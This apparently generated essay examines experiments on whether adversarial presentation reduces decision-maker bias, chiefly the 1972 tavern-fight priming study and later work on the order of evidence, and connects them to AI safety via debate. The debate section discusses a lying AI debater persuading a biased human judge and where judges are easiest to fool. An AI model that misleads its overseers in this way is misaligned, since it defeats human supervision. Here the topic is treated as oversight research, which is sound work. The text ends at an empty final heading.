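# Experiments on adversarial presentation and decision-maker bias, and their bearing on AI debate

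## Two ways of presenting a case, and the claim that one prevents hasty judgment

Someone who has to settle a dispute can learn about it in roughly two ways. They can listen to a representative argue each side's case, or they can investigate the matter personally and question people who know about it. Courts in England and the United States mostly use the first method, while courts in continental Europe mostly use the second. Lawyers have argued for at least a century over which is better at finding the truth, and for most of that time, as Mirjan Damaska (1975) observed in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*, they relied only on impressions and intuitions. In 1972 the social psychologist John Thibaut, the law professor Laurens Walker and their colleague Allan Lind tested one part of the question in the laboratory, namely whether people primed to expect guilt followed that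 expectation less when two opposed presenters read them the evidence. A similar question has since come up in AI research, because some researchers propose that two AI systems should argue for opposed answers in front of a human judge.

### Who gathers the evidence and who asks the questions

In adversarial presentation, a partisan for each side of a dispute presents that side's case to the decision-maker. Damaska, who taught law at the University of Pennsylvania and knew both traditions, described how this works with witnesses. Each party calls its own witnesses and tries to draw favourable information out of them. The lawyer often prepares them, so they may well have told their story in the lawyer's office before telling it in court. The opposing lawyer then cross-examines them, either to cast doubt on them or to extract something useful to the other side. The decision-maker therefore hears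 two one-sided accounts in alternation. A judge may ask questions, but a higher court can reverse the judgment if the judge does so too often. A judge who knows nothing about the case beforehand will also struggle to think of good questions. Jurors mostly listen until the trial is over.

Under inquisitorial procedure, the decision-maker, or an official acting for the court, gathers and examines the evidence. The procedure has nothing to do with the Inquisition, as Diamond and Zeisel noted in their 1977 review of Thibaut and Walker's book *Procedural Justice*. All witnesses are the court's, rather than the prosecution's or the defence's. The judge asks each witness to say what they know in their own words, interrupts only to clarify or to bring them back to the point, and then questions them. The lawyers ask their questions afterwards, when only "a few informational crumbs" remain, in Damaska's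 phrase. A lawyer who rehearsed a witness would come close to committing a crime. The two sides become openly partisan at the end, when each sums up the evidence as it sees it and the defence speaks last.

A judge who will do most of the questioning needs to know something about the case before the trial starts. Continental courts therefore provide a dossier that summarises what the potential witnesses know. By the time the trial starts, this judge has read someone else's account of the facts, whereas the judge in an adversarial trial comes in ignorant of them.

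These are pure types, and actual courts mix them. Spain and the Scandinavian countries let the parties examine witnesses. German law has permitted cross-examination since 1877, though Damaska reported that nobody used the provision. Diamond and Zeisel thought the practical differences between the systems were moderate, which affects what a laboratory comparison can show. Damaska also complained that writers on the subject kept confusing how a court collects evidence with how it hears that evidence at trial. The two are separable, since two partisan lawyers could present material that a neutral official had collected. In his view, whether one side or two collect the evidence has far larger effects than how witnesses give it in court. On that view, an experiment on presentation alone tests only the smaller part of the difference between the systems.

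### Fuller's argument

The best-known psychological argument for the adversarial method comes from Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher. It appeared in a 1958 report by a joint conference of the American Bar Association and the Association of American Law Schools, and in Fuller's talk "The Adversary System", published in 1961. Monroe Freedman, a legal ethics scholar and committed defender of the adversary system, quotes the central passage at length in *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System* (1998).

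Fuller starts with a judge who has to run the inquiry. To decide which testimony is worth hearing, the judge needs a tentative theory of the case, because without one nothing counts as relevant or irrelevant. But at some early point a familiar pattern seems to emerge from the evidence, and the judge applies a ready-made label without waiting for the rest of the proof. The theory has by then made a strong impression, and whatever runs against it gets only "diverted attention". The judge's initial guess about where to look thus becomes the conclusion. Fuller insists that this need not come from prejudice, impatience or laziness. A conscientious judge who wants an orderly hearing can make the same mistake.

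Suppose a warehouse burns down a month after its owner raised the insurance. A judge who has seen several such fires will naturally ask about the owner's debts and who stood to gain. Every answer is relevant if the owner started the fire. The electrician who had complained about the wiring testifies late in the hearing, if at all, and by then the judge may mainly wonder why the electrician is so eager to help the owner.

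Fuller's remedy was to have opposed advocates present the case, which he said "seems the only effective means" of countering people's habit of fitting a case they do not yet fully understand to a pattern they already know. His diagnosis suggests why this might work. A judge who is not running the inquiry doesn't need a theory to guide it. The two advocates have competing theories, and each has a motive to press the evidence that the other's theory makes look unimportant. In the warehouse case, the owner's lawyer would call the electrician to testify and question them at length. The judge may still form an early view, since listeners guess too. So the claim has to be that an early view hardens less when advocates present the case than when the judge runs the inquiry, which experiments can test.

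Fuller was describing a view that forms during the hearing. Most of the experiments study a slightly different kind of decision-maker bias, a leaning towards one verdict that the decision-maker holds before hearing the case and that may or may not be mistaken. The two are related, because the "familiar" pattern has to come from earlier experience. A judge who has seen many guilty defendants of a certain type will probably expect guilt before the hearing and also settle on it too soon once the hearing starts. But a procedure could in principle help with one bias and do little for the other.

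Freedman says that the great majority of American lawyers and judges share Fuller's view, based on intuition and practical experience. He also argues that an inquisitorial judge in practice starts from a dossier that the police have compiled with little real supervision. He cites Bostjan Zupancic, who clerked for investigating magistrates in Ljubljana. Zupancic wrote that someone who opens a file containing only a police report and a prosecutor's request cannot help being partial, because the job has become one of verifying a hypothesis of guilt. This is a believable account of how the process might go wrong, but it is one man's recollection of one Yugoslav court, and we can't tell from it how often the hypothesis was false or how often the magistrate would have dropped it.

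The law professor Peter Brett argued that the inquisitorial judge has one overwhelming advantage, the freedom to look for material that neither party wants to present. Freedman replies that a judge who is free to pursue every line of inquiry is also free to pursue only the one that looked promising at the start. Both points seem right, and which matters more depends on how judges behave in practice.

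Freedman distinguishes Fuller's thesis from one of his own, that partisan lawyers find more evidence because they have a reason to look for it. Freedman's thesis is about what evidence reaches the decision-maker, while Fuller's is about how the decision-maker thinks about that evidence. A judge could prejudge a case despite having all the evidence, or keep an open mind with only half of it.

### Influence, accuracy and felt fairness

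Fuller's claim is much narrower than the claim that adversarial procedure is better, though the two are easy to confuse. "Better" could mean that a prior leaning has less influence on the verdict, that the verdict is more often correct, or that the people involved feel the process was fair. A procedure can do well on any one of these and badly on the others.

Take influence and accuracy. Suppose that eight in ten people who face a certain charge really did the thing, and that a judge leans towards guilt for that reason. Suppose also that in some batch of these cases the evidence is evenly balanced and tells the judge nothing. A judge who follows the leaning will be right about eight times in ten. Remove the leaning and put nothing in its place, and the judge is tossing a coin, so accuracy falls to five in ten. Now make the leaning mistaken, so that only two in ten did it. The same change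 in procedure then raises accuracy from two in ten to five in ten. Whether weakening a prior leaning improves verdicts depends on whether the leaning was any good and on what replaces it. (There are reasons to want it gone even when it is accurate, the presumption of innocence being the obvious one. But those are reasons of justice to the individual, and they don't show that the verdicts will be more accurate.)

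Measuring influence and measuring accuracy also require different experiments. To measure influence, a researcher can give half the participants a leaning and see how far their verdicts differ from those of the rest, without needing to know what really happened. Measuring accuracy requires a right answer to compare with the verdict. Damaska thought this more or less ruled out studying real trials, since there is rarely an independent record of the facts. What counts as a right answer also depends on the question. In a case of fatal reckless driving, he noted, the car's speed is a fairly objective matter, but a court must infer what the driver knew or intended. Whether the driving fell below the legal standard of care is a question of evaluation, and "true" means something different there. He confined his own discussion to facts, mostly external ones such as the car's speed.

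Most readers know Thibaut and Walker's wider programme for its work on perceived fairness. Diamond and Zeisel describe one study in which participants stood trial in a hypothetical business espionage case under one of the two procedures. Both the participants and the people watching favoured the adversarial version. In another study, students from the United States, England, France and Germany all chose adversarial presentation over the alternatives, even though two of those countries don't use it. These findings matter to anyone who wants people to accept court decisions, but they don't show whether the decisions are correct, because a defendant can think a trial fair and still be wrongly convicted.

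In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) begin with the idea that the public must *see* the judicial process as objective and rational, then immediately ask whether the adversary system *produces* objective and rational decisions. The discussion from here on concerns influence and accuracy.

### AI systems as the advocates

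*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a version of adversarial presentation as a way to supervise AI systems whose answers are too complicated for a person to check directly. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. Training is zero-sum, so one system gains what the other loses. The proposal's central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. One system answers Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Because each system attacks the weakest point in the other's case, the argument narrows to something a person can assess, and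 the judge doesn't have to consider everything about every destination.

All of this depends on the judge assessing that last point properly, and prior leanings can interfere with that. Irving and colleagues themselves worry that if a system opens with a falsehood the judge already believes, no reply may be able to dislodge it, because the rebuttal may rest on premises that both systems accept but the judge does not. They connect this worry with *belief bias*, the tendency to evaluate an argument by whether its conclusion fits one's existing beliefs rather than by its logic.

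The formal version of the game makes the difficulty plain. Let $H$ stand for the judge, who sees the question $q$, an argument $x$ from the first system and a reply $y$ from the second, and returns 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". With perfect play, the outcome is "yes" exactly when

$$\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q, x, y) = 1,$$

that is, when the first system can find an argument that convinces the judge whatever the second system replies. Irving and colleagues prove that with a suitable judge and enough turns, perfect play can settle a very large class of problems, including many that the judge could never solve alone. But suppose the judge returns 1 whenever the answer matches a prior belief. Then $y$ makes no difference, and it doesn't matter how capable the second system is. Irving and colleagues accordingly treat it as an open question whether people are good enough judges. If not, they suggest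 taking a majority vote of several judges, giving more weight to those who judge better, or training people to improve.

Irving and colleagues ran one formal experiment, in which the judge was a program trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few visible pixels. Shown six pixels chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one committed to their answers and then took turns choosing the six pixels, the honest one won on 88.9 per cent of the images. It was particularly easy to persuade the judge that a 5 was an 8, or that a 4 was a 9. Irving and colleagues think this was probably an artefact of the rules, which allowed debaters to reveal inked pixels but never blank ones. Even so, in this small example debate raised overall accuracy, while the remaining errors were concentrated where the judge was easiest to fool.

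*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) later introduced new rules under which the honest debater can win without an unmanageable amount of computation. Work on the method continues, for example in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a project with the Australian AI Safety Institute. Making the honest debater's task easier does not by itself make a stubborn judge more open to persuasion.

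Irving and colleagues regarded legal argument as a useful analogy, and thought that knowing when it does and doesn't reach the truth would help in designing debates. They noted that a lawyer has to argue for the client, whereas the systems in their game can choose what to argue for and may even agree. (In experiments, researchers usually assign the sides, which makes the debate more like a courtroom.) Irving and colleagues also suggested taking a subject on which people's unaided answers are prone to bias and testing whether the bias changes as the debate goes from one step to two or three. Thibaut, Walker and Lind had studied a closely related question in human decision-makers 46 years earlier.

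## The 1972 experiment on primed decision-makers

Thibaut, Walker and Lind did their work at the University of North Carolina as part of "Human Behavior and the Legal Process," a project funded by the National Science Foundation. They reported the experiment in *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decisionmaking*, published in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1972, and Thibaut and Walker described it again in chapter six of their 1975 book *Procedural Justice*. Diamond and Zeisel, reviewing the book, got the impression that Thibaut and Walker considered this their most important study because they took it as experimental support for Fuller.

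The details below come from two later accounts rather than from the article or the book. Damaska describes the materials, the two forms of presentation and the main comparisons. Diamond and Zeisel explain how the researchers created the leaning towards guilt, and also describe the variation in order and the recency effect. The accounts agree on the central result. Neither gives the number of students in each group, the average verdicts or the test statistics, so they show the direction of the effect but not its size.

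The researchers took their definition of bias from Fuller, who wrote of a tendency to judge "too swiftly in terms of the familiar". To test it, they narrowed it to an expectation that the defendant is guilty. Fuller's own concern was views that form during the hearing, and the experiment also bears on these because the students gave judgments partway through the evidence as well as at the end.

### Priming, the law and the fifty facts

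The judges were college students. The experimenters read half of them a series of cases involving the kind of conduct they would later judge, and in most of these cases the conduct was unlawful. The other half were not primed towards guilt in this way.

The procedure taught the students only that people who do this sort of thing have usually broken the law, which is roughly what an experienced judge might come to believe after some years on the bench. They heard nothing about the defendant himself, such as a criminal record or a newspaper report of his confession. In that respect the priming fits Fuller's argument well. It fits less well in that a judge's expectation rests on years of cases, while the students' expectation came from a single session. A newly acquired leaning may also be easier to change, so a procedure that works against it might do less against an old one.

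Because the experimenters decided who heard the priming cases, they could attribute differences between primed and unprimed students to the priming. This would have been much harder if they had looked for students who already distrusted defendants. Such students probably differ from others in many ways, such as how closely they listen to a prosecutor.

All the students then judged the same case, about a fight in a tavern. Someone had assaulted the defendant, and he had responded with force. Nobody disputed that he had done it. The students had to decide whether his response was lawful self-defence or excessive force.

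The experimenters gave the participants two legal standards for self-defence. Under the subjective standard, a person defending himself may not use more force than he himself thinks necessary. Under the objective standard, he may not use more force than a reasonable person would think necessary in the circumstances. The standards can lead to different verdicts if, for example, a man mistakes a bunch of keys for a knife and hits his attacker with a chair. If he really believed he saw a knife, he has a defence under the subjective standard, however foolish the belief. Under the objective standard, he has one only if a reasonable person could have made the same mistake. Damaska thought the two standards raised some subtle difficulties for anyone deciding the case, but he set these aside as probably unimportant, reasoning that people in simulated trials are less reluctant to convict than people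 in real ones.

The case consisted of fifty brief factual statements, twenty-five suggesting that the force was justified and twenty-five that it wasn't. The researchers constructed the two sets with a scaling technique. Scaling generally means having people rate how strongly each statement points one way or the other, then choosing statements by those ratings rather than by the researcher's own sense of what sounds incriminating. There were no witnesses and no cross-examination. The students received the statements as facts and, as far as Damaska could tell from the article, had no reason to doubt them. Their task was to weigh the facts and apply the law.

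An even split makes any prior leaning easier to detect, because a small influence can decide the verdict when the evidence is balanced. If forty of the fifty facts had pointed to guilt, nearly everyone would have convicted, primed or not, and the procedure would have made little difference. The result therefore applies most directly to close cases.

### One presenter or two

In the adversarial condition, two students sat at separate tables. The student at the table marked "prosecution" announced the twenty-five damaging facts, and the student at the table marked "defense" announced the twenty-five favourable ones. In the single-presenter condition, one person announced all fifty, keeping the damaging facts together and the favourable facts together, as in the adversarial condition. The researchers meant the single presenter to stand for inquisitorial procedure, a label that critics soon disputed.

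The students who were judging only listened, and they heard the same statements in the same two blocks whichever condition they were in. The presentations differed in whether a second person took over at the halfway point and whether the tables identified each speaker as representing one side. Because these two changes always came together, a listener in the adversarial condition might have responded to the partisanship, or simply to a new voice signalling that something different was about to begin. Two neutral presenters, each reading one block, would have helped to separate these possibilities, but neither account mentions such a condition.

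The researchers also varied the order, so that some students heard the facts suggesting lawful conduct first and others heard the facts suggesting unlawful conduct first. If the prosecution had always gone first, any tendency to give more weight to what comes last would have helped the defence in every session, and the researchers could not have separated this effect from the persuasiveness of the facts. Two states of priming, two forms of presentation and two orders made eight combinations.

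Besides a final verdict, the researchers collected interim judgments, which were ratings the students gave after hearing only part of the evidence. A final verdict doesn't show how someone reached it. One judge may stay undecided until the last fact, while another decides after five minutes that the defendant is guilty and then slowly changes their mind. If both reach the same verdict, only an interim judgment can show that the second judged too swiftly, in Fuller's sense.

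### What the students decided

Students who had heard the series of mostly unlawful cases gave more guilty verdicts than students who hadn't. This result mainly confirmed that the priming had worked, which was necessary for testing whether either form of presentation could counteract a bias.

Primed students who heard everything from one presenter found the defendant guilty significantly more often than those who heard a prosecutor and a defender. Among unprimed students, the form of presentation made no statistically significant difference.

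The two conditions differed most at an interim stage, when primed students had heard only the incriminating facts. Those listening to a single presenter had moved further towards guilt than those listening to a prosecutor. Both groups had heard one person read the same twenty-five statements, so the difference must have come from how the students saw the speaker or the situation. Students who heard the prosecutor may have discounted the facts because a partisan was reading them, or the second table may have reminded them that there was more to come.

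This interim result is the part of the experiment closest to what Fuller described. But if the gap was widest halfway through, it must have narrowed by the end, presumably because some of the students who had leaned strongly towards guilt under a single presenter moved back once they heard the favourable facts. The smaller final difference matters more to someone who cares only about verdicts.

An early opinion can do further damage when the person who holds it is running the inquiry. Damaska points out that a judge's preconceptions influence the questions the judge puts to witnesses, so the judge may not ask a question that might have brought out evidence against the opinion. The students could not do this kind of damage, because they would receive the twenty-five favourable facts however firmly they believed in the defendant's guilt at the halfway point. The experiment therefore bears on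 the harm that Fuller described, in which contrary evidence gets too little attention, but not on the harm of failing to ask for it.

### Why the difference between differences matters

The drop in findings of guilt with two presenters does not by itself show that the format reduced bias. The presence of a defender might make everyone more lenient, including people with no prior leaning. The primed students would then convict less often, but the priming would influence them as much as before.

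The table below gives two invented sets of results, in percentages of students finding the defendant guilty. They are not the experiment's own figures.

| Invented result | One presenter, unprimed | One presenter, primed | Two presenters, unprimed | Two presenters, primed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone becomes more lenient | 50 | 70 | 35 | 55 |
| Priming loses influence | 50 | 75 | 50 | 60 |

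Only the second row would support the claim that adversarial presentation counteracts bias. In that row, having two presenters reduces the effect of priming from twenty-five percentage points to ten, although it reduces findings of guilt by only seven and a half points overall. In the first row, two presenters reduce findings of guilt by fifteen points overall, from an average of 60 percent to 45 percent, but priming adds twenty points under either form of presentation.

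Statisticians call this pattern an interaction, which means that the effect of one thing depends on the level of another. If $g$ is the proportion of students finding the defendant guilty, the quantity of interest is

$$D = (g_{\text{primed, one}} - g_{\text{unprimed, one}}) - (g_{\text{primed, two}} - g_{\text{unprimed, two}}),$$

which is the effect of priming with one presenter minus the effect of priming with two. In the table, $D$ is 0 in the first row and 15 percentage points in the second. The terms can also be rearranged:

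$$D = (g_{\text{primed, one}} - g_{\text{primed, two}}) - (g_{\text{unprimed, one}} - g_{\text{unprimed, two}}).$$

The same number is also the effect of presentation on primed students minus its effect on unprimed ones. Diamond and Zeisel report that priming had a greater effect when students heard a single presenter. Damaska instead compares the forms of presentation, reporting a significant difference between them among primed students and none among unprimed students.

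Diamond and Zeisel's description is more useful here than Damaska's because it compares the two effects of priming directly. Damaska's would not be enough by itself, because a difference that fails to reach statistical significance isn't the same as no difference, particularly in a small experiment. Suppose two presenters had reduced findings of guilt by fifteen points among primed students, a statistically significant difference, and by twelve points among unprimed students, which narrowly missed significance. It would be true that there was a significant difference in one group and no significant difference in the other. But $D$ would be only three points, and the sensible conclusion would be that two presenters make people lenient.

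The missing group sizes matter most for the interaction, which is harder to measure than a simple difference because it involves four groups, each of which adds some chance variation. If the groups are equally large and equally variable, the standard error of $D$ (its typical chance error) is about 1.4 times that of the difference between the two primed groups alone. Measuring $D$ as precisely as that difference would therefore require twice as many people in each group. Damaska also mentions that the students sat in panels, but he doesn't say whether the members talked to each other before deciding. If they did, five students on one panel would provide less information than five students judging separately.

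The tavern case had no correct verdict, so the experiment measured influence and not accuracy. Without the unprimed students for comparison, it could not have detected bias, because nobody could have called a conviction rate of, say, 60 per cent too high.

### The order of the facts

The side presented last had more impact on the verdict. Diamond and Zeisel list this recency effect as a general finding, alongside the effect of priming. Because the order varied, the recency effect should not have caused the difference between one presenter and two, provided that each form of presentation had the same mix of orders.

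It does fit awkwardly with Fuller's account. If first impressions had stuck in the way he feared, the side that went first should have had the advantage. Instead the students seem to have given the later facts more weight, or to have remembered them better. The two findings can still both be true. People may commit themselves too early, as the interim judgments suggest, and then also overreact to the last thing they hear. But the recency effect tells against the stronger version of Fuller's worry, in which the early view hardens so much that later evidence barely registers. (A listener who has to sit through all the evidence may of course behave differently from a judge who is choosing what to hear next.)

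The recency effect is also easier to call a mistake than the effect of priming. Consider an idealised judge who treats the question as one of probability and the fifty facts as independent clues. Lawfulness isn't really a matter of probability, so this is a simplification, but it helps to separate the two effects. Let $G$ mean that the force was unlawful and let $e_1, \dots, e_{50}$ be the facts. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

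$$\log \frac{P(G \mid e_1, \dots, e_{50})}{P(\text{not } G \mid e_1, \dots, e_{50})} = \log \frac{P(G)}{P(\text{not } G)} + \sum_{i=1}^{50} \log \frac{P(e_i \mid G)}{P(e_i \mid \text{not } G)}.$$

The first term on the right is the judge's opinion before hearing the facts, and the sum is what the facts contribute. The order of the facts doesn't affect the sum. So if reversing the two blocks changes the verdict, as it did for these students, people are combining the evidence incorrectly, and we can tell this without knowing whether the defendant was guilty.

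Priming is different because it can affect even an idealised judge's conclusion. If the two sets of facts are equally strong, they cancel out and the judge ends up where they started. Someone who has learned that this kind of conduct is usually unlawful, and who believes that those cases are a fair sample, would still lean towards "unlawful". So the students who followed their priming weren't necessarily irrational, and those who resisted it under adversarial presentation weren't necessarily reasoning better.

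Neither account makes clear whether using two presenters also reduced the recency effect. It might even have increased the effect, if listeners pay renewed attention to a new speaker. Pennington (1982), in *Witnesses and Their Testimony*, questioned whether experiments of this type resemble a courtroom closely enough to show that the side that speaks last has the advantage in real trials.

### What the researchers concluded

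Freedman quotes the article's conclusion that the adversary mode "apparently counteracts judge or juror bias in favor of a given outcome". The "apparently" is fair, but the rest of the claim goes beyond what the experiment tested, partly because it used college students in place of judges and jurors.

"A given outcome" could be guilt or innocence, but in both accounts the students were either primed towards guilt or not primed at all, and neither account mentions a group primed to expect lawful conduct. At least two explanations therefore fit the result. Adversarial presentation might weaken whatever expectation people bring with them, as the researchers concluded. Or seeing a defender might make people hesitate to convict, but only when something is already pushing them towards conviction, so that unprimed students show little change. Only the first explanation predicts that someone who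 arrives expecting innocence would be more willing to convict after hearing two presenters than after hearing one.

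## Repetitions, the order of evidence, and why two presenters might help

Thibaut, Walker and Lind tested American students on one case, a tavern fight, after priming them in one direction. The students had presumably seen many prosecutors and defenders on television, which may have taught them to be wary of a speaker identified as the prosecutor. People from countries where the judge asks the questions may not have learned this, so the result needed repeating abroad, preferably by other researchers.

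### The repetitions

Lind, Thibaut and Walker studied the question abroad, in a cross-cultural comparison that the *Virginia Law Review* published in 1976. A year later, Diamond and Zeisel wrote that Thibaut and Walker had gone to France, Germany and England to repeat experiments from their book. The only foreign results in Diamond and Zeisel's review concern which procedure students preferred, so it leaves open whether the bias experiment's interaction between priming and presentation reappeared there, and how large it was. Diamond and Zeisel still wanted to see the findings repeated with people more representative than college students.

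Studies of which procedure people prefer do not repeat the bias experiment, because someone may like the adversarial version better and still follow a prior expectation just as closely under it. Lind, Huo and Tyler (1994) list three such preference studies, published between 1974 and 1978, which compared Americans with people from several Western European countries and found only minor differences in preference.

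Even if the 1976 results had matched perfectly, they would have come from the original team. An independent group would probably write its own case and priming, which would show whether the effect depends on something peculiar to the tavern fight. *Judicial Decision-Making* (Engel, 2022) surveys experiments on how judges decide. It cites only the 1972 article for the claim that adversarial procedure reduces an induced bias, and it includes no direct repetition by an independent group. Engel left out research on juries, which he thought would need its own paper, so he could have missed a repetition with mock jurors. Still, this is thin support for a finding that lawyers have quoted for fifty years.

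### Which side goes last

Researchers have studied the order of evidence much more than the number of presenters. Walker and Thibaut, with Virginia Andreoli, tested it in a separate experiment, published in the *Yale Law Journal* in 1972, which became chapter seven of *Procedural Justice*. They varied which side went first and whether the evidence ran from weak to strong or from strong to weak.

Crossing the two made sense because going last might help for two reasons. Listeners may give extra weight to the second side's whole case, or they may just remember the last few facts they heard. If only the last few facts matter, a side that goes second but saves its weakest evidence for the end should lose most of the advantage. Engel, Glöckner and Timme (2017) report in *Defendant Should Have the Last Word* that Walker and his colleagues found a significant recency effect, an advantage for the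 side that went last, in three of the four conditions. Diamond and Zeisel thought the experiment supported some of the conclusions from the bias study, where the side presented last had also done better.

This matters in practice because courts differ on which side speaks last. In American federal criminal trials, the prosecution closes first, the defence answers, and the prosecution then replies. German law guarantees that the defendant speaks last. If recency effects are strong, the American rule helps the prosecution.

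Spottswood (2015), in *Ordering Proof*, expects the opposite effect in most real trials. He thinks the party that speaks first has the advantage, because its evidence is easier to remember and because a judge or juror who has formed a working theory will look for evidence that confirms it. He expects recency when people face a lot of difficult evidence and have to decide immediately, whereas American jurors usually decide after a pause for instructions. On this view, the students in the laboratory showed recency partly because they gave a verdict right after hearing fifty facts. Spottswood would keep the two advocates but have a neutral person open the trial by describing the dispute, and also propose the order of the witnesses.

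Other experiments have had mixed results. Pennington's 1982 study produced more guilty verdicts when the witnesses who suggested guilt came first, but in several later experiments the evidence presented last had more influence. Two recent sets of experiments help to explain the difference, and both are also relevant to the interim judgments that Thibaut, Walker and Lind collected.

Engel and colleagues used a case in which a company accuses an employee of stealing money from its safe. The evidence against him included an eyewitness and the fact that few people knew the access code. The strongest evidence in his favour was that someone had seen him shortly afterwards in a place he could hardly have reached in time. Participants read the evidence on a screen, one item at a time, and could not go back.

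In the first study, 221 people read either all the incriminating evidence first or a mixture throughout. Those who read the incriminating evidence first, and so ended on the favourable evidence, thought guilt less probable, by about 12 percentage points among people who gave no interim judgment. They also convicted less often, but that difference was not statistically significant. The second study, with 332 people, added an order in which the favourable evidence came first. Halfway through the evidence, Engel and colleagues asked roughly half the participants which way they leaned. The table gives their statistical model's estimates for these people.

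| Order of evidence | Leaned towards guilt halfway | Convicted at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Incriminating first | 60.5% | 32.6% |
| Mixed throughout | 26.7% | 45.0% |
| Favourable first | 11.9% | 57.6% |

The ranking reversed completely, and the people who leaned most towards guilt halfway through were the least likely to convict. So their early view did not stop them from responding to later evidence. If anything, they responded to it too much, since everyone in the second study had read the same items by the end.

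This is evidence against a simple version of Fuller's worry, though the early leaning may still have had some effect. Among people who read the evidence in the same order, those who leaned towards guilt halfway through later rated the probability of guilt about 24 percentage points higher than those who leaned towards innocence. The leaning need not have caused this difference, because a person who trusts eyewitnesses will tend to lean towards guilt halfway through and will still trust the eyewitness at the end.

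Engel and colleagues also found that people who were asked which way they were leaning decided much like people who weren't asked, and concluded that legal systems need not worry about provisional assessments. That conclusion seems too strong, because the people who weren't asked probably formed a leaning too. The comparison shows that *stating* a leaning does little harm, but it can't show whether forming one does.

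How often people state a view may matter more. In *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, Qiao and Lagnado gave 159 people a case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, an English mother wrongly convicted of murdering her two baby sons, with four items of evidence for each side. One group gave a judgment after every item, and the other only after each block of four. In the first group, the average estimate of the probability of guilt was 67 per cent when the prosecution's evidence came last and 48 per cent when the defence's did. In the second, order made no significant difference. A direct test of the difference between the groups also found that the effect of order depended on how often people gave judgments.

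In their second experiment, 93 people judged the first block item by item and the second block as a whole. The averages were 61 per cent with the prosecution last and 55 per cent with the defence last, a difference that could easily be chance. With so few people, the experiment might have missed a modest recency effect, but there was nothing like the 19-point gap. People seem to overreact to late evidence mostly when they have to revise their opinion after each piece of it.

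The North Carolina students gave interim ratings too, which may have helped create the reported recency effect. A single rating at the halfway point probably wouldn't have done so, because Qiao and Lagnado's block-by-block group also gave one, but repeated ratings during the second half might have. But Engel and colleagues found recency even among people who gave no interim judgment. Their participants saw each item once and separately, which is closer to hearing someone read out fifty facts, and memory may account for some of the effect in both cases.

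### How a second presenter could reduce bias

Order can't explain why two presenters did better than one, because Thibaut, Walker and Lind varied the order under both. Diamond and Zeisel suggest that listeners discount what partisans tell them. A student who hears damaging facts from someone at the prosecution's table knows that it is this person's job to read them out, while one who hears them from a neutral reader may assume that the reader is giving a balanced picture, and so listen less critically. Diamond and Zeisel connect this with attribution theory, which is about how people infer the reasons for someone's behaviour.

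The suggestion is plausible, but it takes more than discounting to produce the final result. Use the logarithm of the odds of guilt again, and let $b$ be the leaning that priming gave the students. The researchers made the two blocks of facts about equally strong, so let $S$ be the strength of either. Let $w_g$ be the weight a listener gives to the damaging facts and $w_f$ the weight the listener gives to the favourable ones. After both blocks, the listener's position is

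$$L = b + (w_g - w_f)S.$$

If a listener discounts both partisans equally and otherwise weighs the facts fairly, then $w_g = w_f$. When the evidence is balanced, the two blocks cancel and $L = b$. Distrusting both sides therefore doesn't reduce the leaning that priming gave the listener, who ends up with the same leaning as they would have with a neutral reader.

For discounting to help, priming must also have made the damaging facts seem weightier than the favourable ones. With a neutral reader, an invented listener with $b = 0.4$ and $S = 2$ gives the damaging facts their full weight of 1 but the favourable ones only 0.8, so $L = 0.8$, or a probability of guilt of about 69 per cent. If the same listener halves both weights because the speakers are partisans, $L$ falls to 0.6, or about 65 per cent. Discounting halves the part of the bias that came from weighing the facts unfairly but leaves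 the original leaning unchanged.

The same numbers give a much larger gap halfway through. After only the damaging facts, $L = b + w_g S$, which puts the probability of guilt at about 92 per cent with a neutral reader and 80 per cent with a prosecutor. This 12-point gap shrinks to about four points by the end. Thibaut, Walker and Lind saw roughly this pattern in their primed students, with the widest difference at the interim stage. But the account also implies that *unprimed* students should be more cautious halfway through when listening to a prosecutor, even if their final verdicts are the same.

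Another possibility is that listeners see from the second table that someone will answer the prosecution, so they keep an open mind until that person has spoken. This too explains the interim gap easily, but it explains the final verdicts less easily, because by then everyone has heard all fifty facts. Waiting could improve a verdict only if people who don't wait make up their minds early and then hear the favourable facts less fairly, so this explanation depends on Fuller having been right about early labels.

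Diamond and Zeisel also say that the results fit the psychologist Jack Brehm's theory of reactance, which holds that people resist when they feel someone is restricting their freedom to choose. They don't explain how it would work. Primed students moved furthest towards guilt with a lone presenter, who should have met the most resistance if people resisted any single source that tried to steer them. The theory fits better if people resent an open attempt to get a conviction, which a prosecutor makes and a neutral reader doesn't. Even then the pressure was mild, since the student at the prosecution's table only announced facts.

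Three variations on the 1972 set-up would help distinguish these explanations. The table shows how far primed students should move towards guilt when they hear the damaging facts, compared with students in the original conditions.

| Explanation | A reader labelled "prosecution", with no defender to follow | A neutral reader who announces that the favourable facts come next | A prosecutor who pushes harder for conviction |
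|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners discount partisans | Less than with a neutral reader | As far as with any neutral reader | Much the same as with the original prosecutor |
| Listeners wait for an answer | As far as with a neutral reader | Less than with the original neutral reader | Much the same as with the original prosecutor |
| Listeners resist pressure | Less than with a neutral reader | As far as with any neutral reader | Less than with the original prosecutor |

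Listeners may also discount an advocate's evidence by reasoning about why the advocate chose it. A prosecutor would normally use the best evidence available. If that evidence is that the defendant once raised his voice in a shop, a listener may reasonably conclude that there is nothing better, and feel less sure of his guilt than before. The same remark would be just one more minor fact if it came from a neutral reader, who isn't choosing facts to win. If listeners reason this way, weak evidence should backfire when it comes from an advocate, while strong evidence should keep most of its force. Engel's survey mentions a related finding that when an expert witness says evidence supports a claim only weakly, fact-finders tend to treat it as evidence against the claim. Such reasoning would also make it risky for an advocate to begin with weak evidence and save the best for last, at least if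 the listener is already drawing conclusions.

### Testing the explanations

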